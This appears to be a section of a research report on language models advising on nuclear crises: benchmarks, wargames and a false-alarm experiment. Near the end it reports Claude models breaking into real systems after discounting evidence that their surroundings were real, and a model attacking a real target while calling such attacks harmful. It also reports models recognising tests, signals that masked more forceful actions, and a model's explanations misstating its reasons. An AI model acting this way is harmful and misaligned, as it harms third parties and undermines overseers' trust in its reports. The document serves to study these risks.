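Researchers can also describe a crisis to a language model and record what it recommends. This doesn't require access to the model's internal numbers, so people outside the company that built it can run thousands of trials. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes an early example, a wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. More detailed studies followed in 2026.

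### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and acquiring nuclear weapons. The scenarios don't name the country the model is advising, so the researchers could put different countries into the same situation. They filled in the countries and some extra sentences to make 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

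In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Answers to variants of one scenario tend to be similar, so Claude's record is closer to 76 independent trials than to thousands. The zero-failure bound would then still allow nuclear use in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

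A model's restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini rejected such agreements about 70% of the time, although only GLM was among the most forceful in a crisis. All eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

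The benchmark's questions have no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not put them to human experts. It can therefore show that GLM recommends nuclear threats about three times as often as ERNIE, but not which model gives better advice.

The fixed list of options also affected some answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four areas, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them. In 70% of cases, at least one of two reviewers matched the proposal to the model's usual answer.

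### Asking the same question again

A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The table also shows how often the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
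| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% figure makes the model look less consistent than it is, because it counts only prompts where all five answers matched. If every prompt had one answer that came up 84.5% of the time, all five would match on 0.845⁵, or about 43%, of prompts. At least four of the five would then match on about 83% of prompts, but they did so on only 67%. The prompts must therefore differ a good deal. The model gives almost the same answer every time on some prompts and is close to evenly split between answers on others.

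The researchers also shuffled the order of the options on every run, so part of the disagreement may come from the order rather than the random choice of words. The effect seems small overall, since models chose each position between 17% and 23% of the time and an even split would be 20%. These figures are averages, so the effect could still be larger on particular prompts.

DeepSeek was one of the two most escalatory models, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. It might advise an official to threaten a nuclear strike, then recommend a non-nuclear response when asked the same question again. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

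### The advised country and added sentences

Changing the name of the country a model was advising had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied within a scenario. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, but Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

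Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias. An average over countries can still mislead a forecaster. If a US command wanted to know what advice it would receive, the relevant figure would be the 10% for the United States. The 31% for North Korea would matter to it only if it used a model to guess what North Korea's leaders might do.

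The researchers also tested the effect of adding two sentences, one stating that the situation threatened the state's survival and the next raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. When it mentioned a tactical strike, only DeepSeek's share changed clearly, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together, so it's unclear which of them had the effect.

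All the prompts were in English, and the language may also affect what models recommend. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

### Payne's crisis games

The benchmark tests a single decision, but in a real crisis an opponent responds. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

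On each turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and itself, and predicted the opponent's next action before choosing its own move. The move consisted of a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

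Payne distinguishes four levels of nuclear escalation. Signalling includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration or moving them forward. Tactical use is a strike on a military target, a strategic threat is a threat to destroy cities, and strategic war is an attack that destroys them. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

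| Level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

News reports concentrated on a figure of 95%, which appears in the study twice with different meanings. Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies the figure to nuclear use, while King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling. The figure for tactical use is higher than the rate for individual players, which was about three quarters, because it includes games in which only one side reached that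 level.

The count of tactical nuclear use also seems to include every action ranked above it, two of which are threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with a nuclear strike may be somewhat below 95%.

Strategic war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, even a signal, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more forceful. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the software turned both into strategic war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that each model's totals include them. Payne explains the two accidental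 wars in the text, but they account for all of GPT-5.2's 14% rate of strategic war.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. Claude's usual peak level was nearly the same in both kinds of game.

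The other models had to predict GPT-5.2's actions, and they got the most important ones wrong. In one game, the prompt told both leaders that defeat would destroy their regime. By Payne's account, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, near the deadline, Gemini cited that record and predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose the tactical strikes that the accident rule then made worse. Gemini had plenty of evidence about GPT-5.2, but little of it came from turns when holding back meant almost certain defeat.

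Claude's public signals would also have misled anyone who extrapolated from quiet periods. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% of the time at middle levels, where 70% of its actions were more forceful than it had announced.

The deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Two of those scenarios, but none of the open-ended ones, described a threat to the existence of the country or the regime. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the two effects, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline caused the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

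### Whether the rules invited escalation

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring helps explain it, because a side that concedes takes a less forceful action than its opponent and so loses territory, which brings it closer to defeat. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the models were told that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, that success required "decisive nuclear action". The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so when Gemini played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions.

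Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models. Each model played both sides, and the three behaved very differently under the same instructions, so Payne argues that the setting did not determine the outcome. This is a good answer to the claim that the prompts explain everything. But if the rules made all three models more likely to escalate by a similar amount, the models would still differ from one another, and the rules would still be partly responsible for the high overall rate.

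In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put two AI players into a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the menu, and they say they don't know which difference mattered.

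Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while they express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training text. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model could learn coercive strategies from its training text and use them only when a game gives it something to win.

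GPT-5.2 took part in both the benchmark and Payne's games, but the results are only roughly comparable because danger can build from turn to turn in a game and not across the benchmark's separate questions. In the benchmark, where there was nothing to win, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 64% of its appearances. The larger number of opportunities doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, and the scoring, the deadlines or the opponent's moves probably contributed.

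League and Dawson propose a better test, in which researchers would run one scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of a model, changing the goals and the menu of options separately.

### A false warning

The benchmark and the games test strategic choices. The other side's intentions are somewhat uncertain, but the model doesn't have to judge from ambiguous sensor data whether an attack is under way. A model's rate of nuclear threats in these studies therefore doesn't predict whether it would have believed the report that Petrov rejected, let alone how a classifier trained on satellite tracks would behave.

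In one of Payne's scenarios, intelligence agencies tell the leader "with high confidence" that the opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack. This is a little closer to an alarm situation, but the model receives no data to check the report against, and the prompt adds that hesitation means annihilation.

An undergraduate thesis, summarised by Tao in *AI-nuclear integration*, describes the experiment closest to a false alarm. The experiment tested 113 people and two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but this assessment put the chance of a launch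 at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Share that struck first in the last crisis | Without the AI assessment | With an assessment that had been reliable so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 90% |

Among people who had seen the supposed AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, only 9.1% struck first. This suggests that training exercises should include software failures.

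GPT-3.5's explanations were also unreliable. In five of the nine runs where it launched, it described the indicators as dangerous and did not mention the assessment, although it had never launched on the indicators alone. An officer reading such an explanation would think that two sources agreed when there was only one. Tao therefore recommends that AI advisers not read each other's output.

People and GPT-4 tended to strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61%, while GPT-3.5 tended to do so above about 54%. Under the cost-threshold rule, a threshold of 61% implies that a needless nuclear strike is about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. At 54% the ratio is about 1.2, and few strategists would defend either ratio.

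Each figure for the language models comes from only ten runs. Even if the assessment had no effect on GPT-4, there would be about a 4% chance of all four launches falling in the group that received the assessment. Tao used a single wording of the prompts and did not test whether advice from a human expert had the same effect. The indicators were written descriptions, so even this experiment leaves out the step from sensor readings to a warning. Comparable tests of current models are hard to find.

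### From a staged crisis to a real one

A model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's standard tests. A conflict between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" is at least as easy to recognise as a test. A model that takes such a crisis for a game may play to win, but it might be more careful in a real command centre. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that results from abstract scenarios give limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

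More realistic scenarios have a different problem, which is that a model may repeat history instead of responding to the situation. The AI player apparently did this in a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran. It always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. If a model also repeats history in a replay of the Cuban missile crisis, its restraint there is poor evidence that it would show restraint in a crisis nobody has written about.

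A model can also mistake a real event for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. NORAD's staff faced the reverse problem in November 1979, when they had to recognise that an apparent raid was simulated. An AI adviser that has practised on thousands of simulated attacks would also have to recognise a real one.

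Telling a model that a situation is real may not stop it from acting harmfully. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a separate incident from July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement predicted its conduct poorly. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real event.
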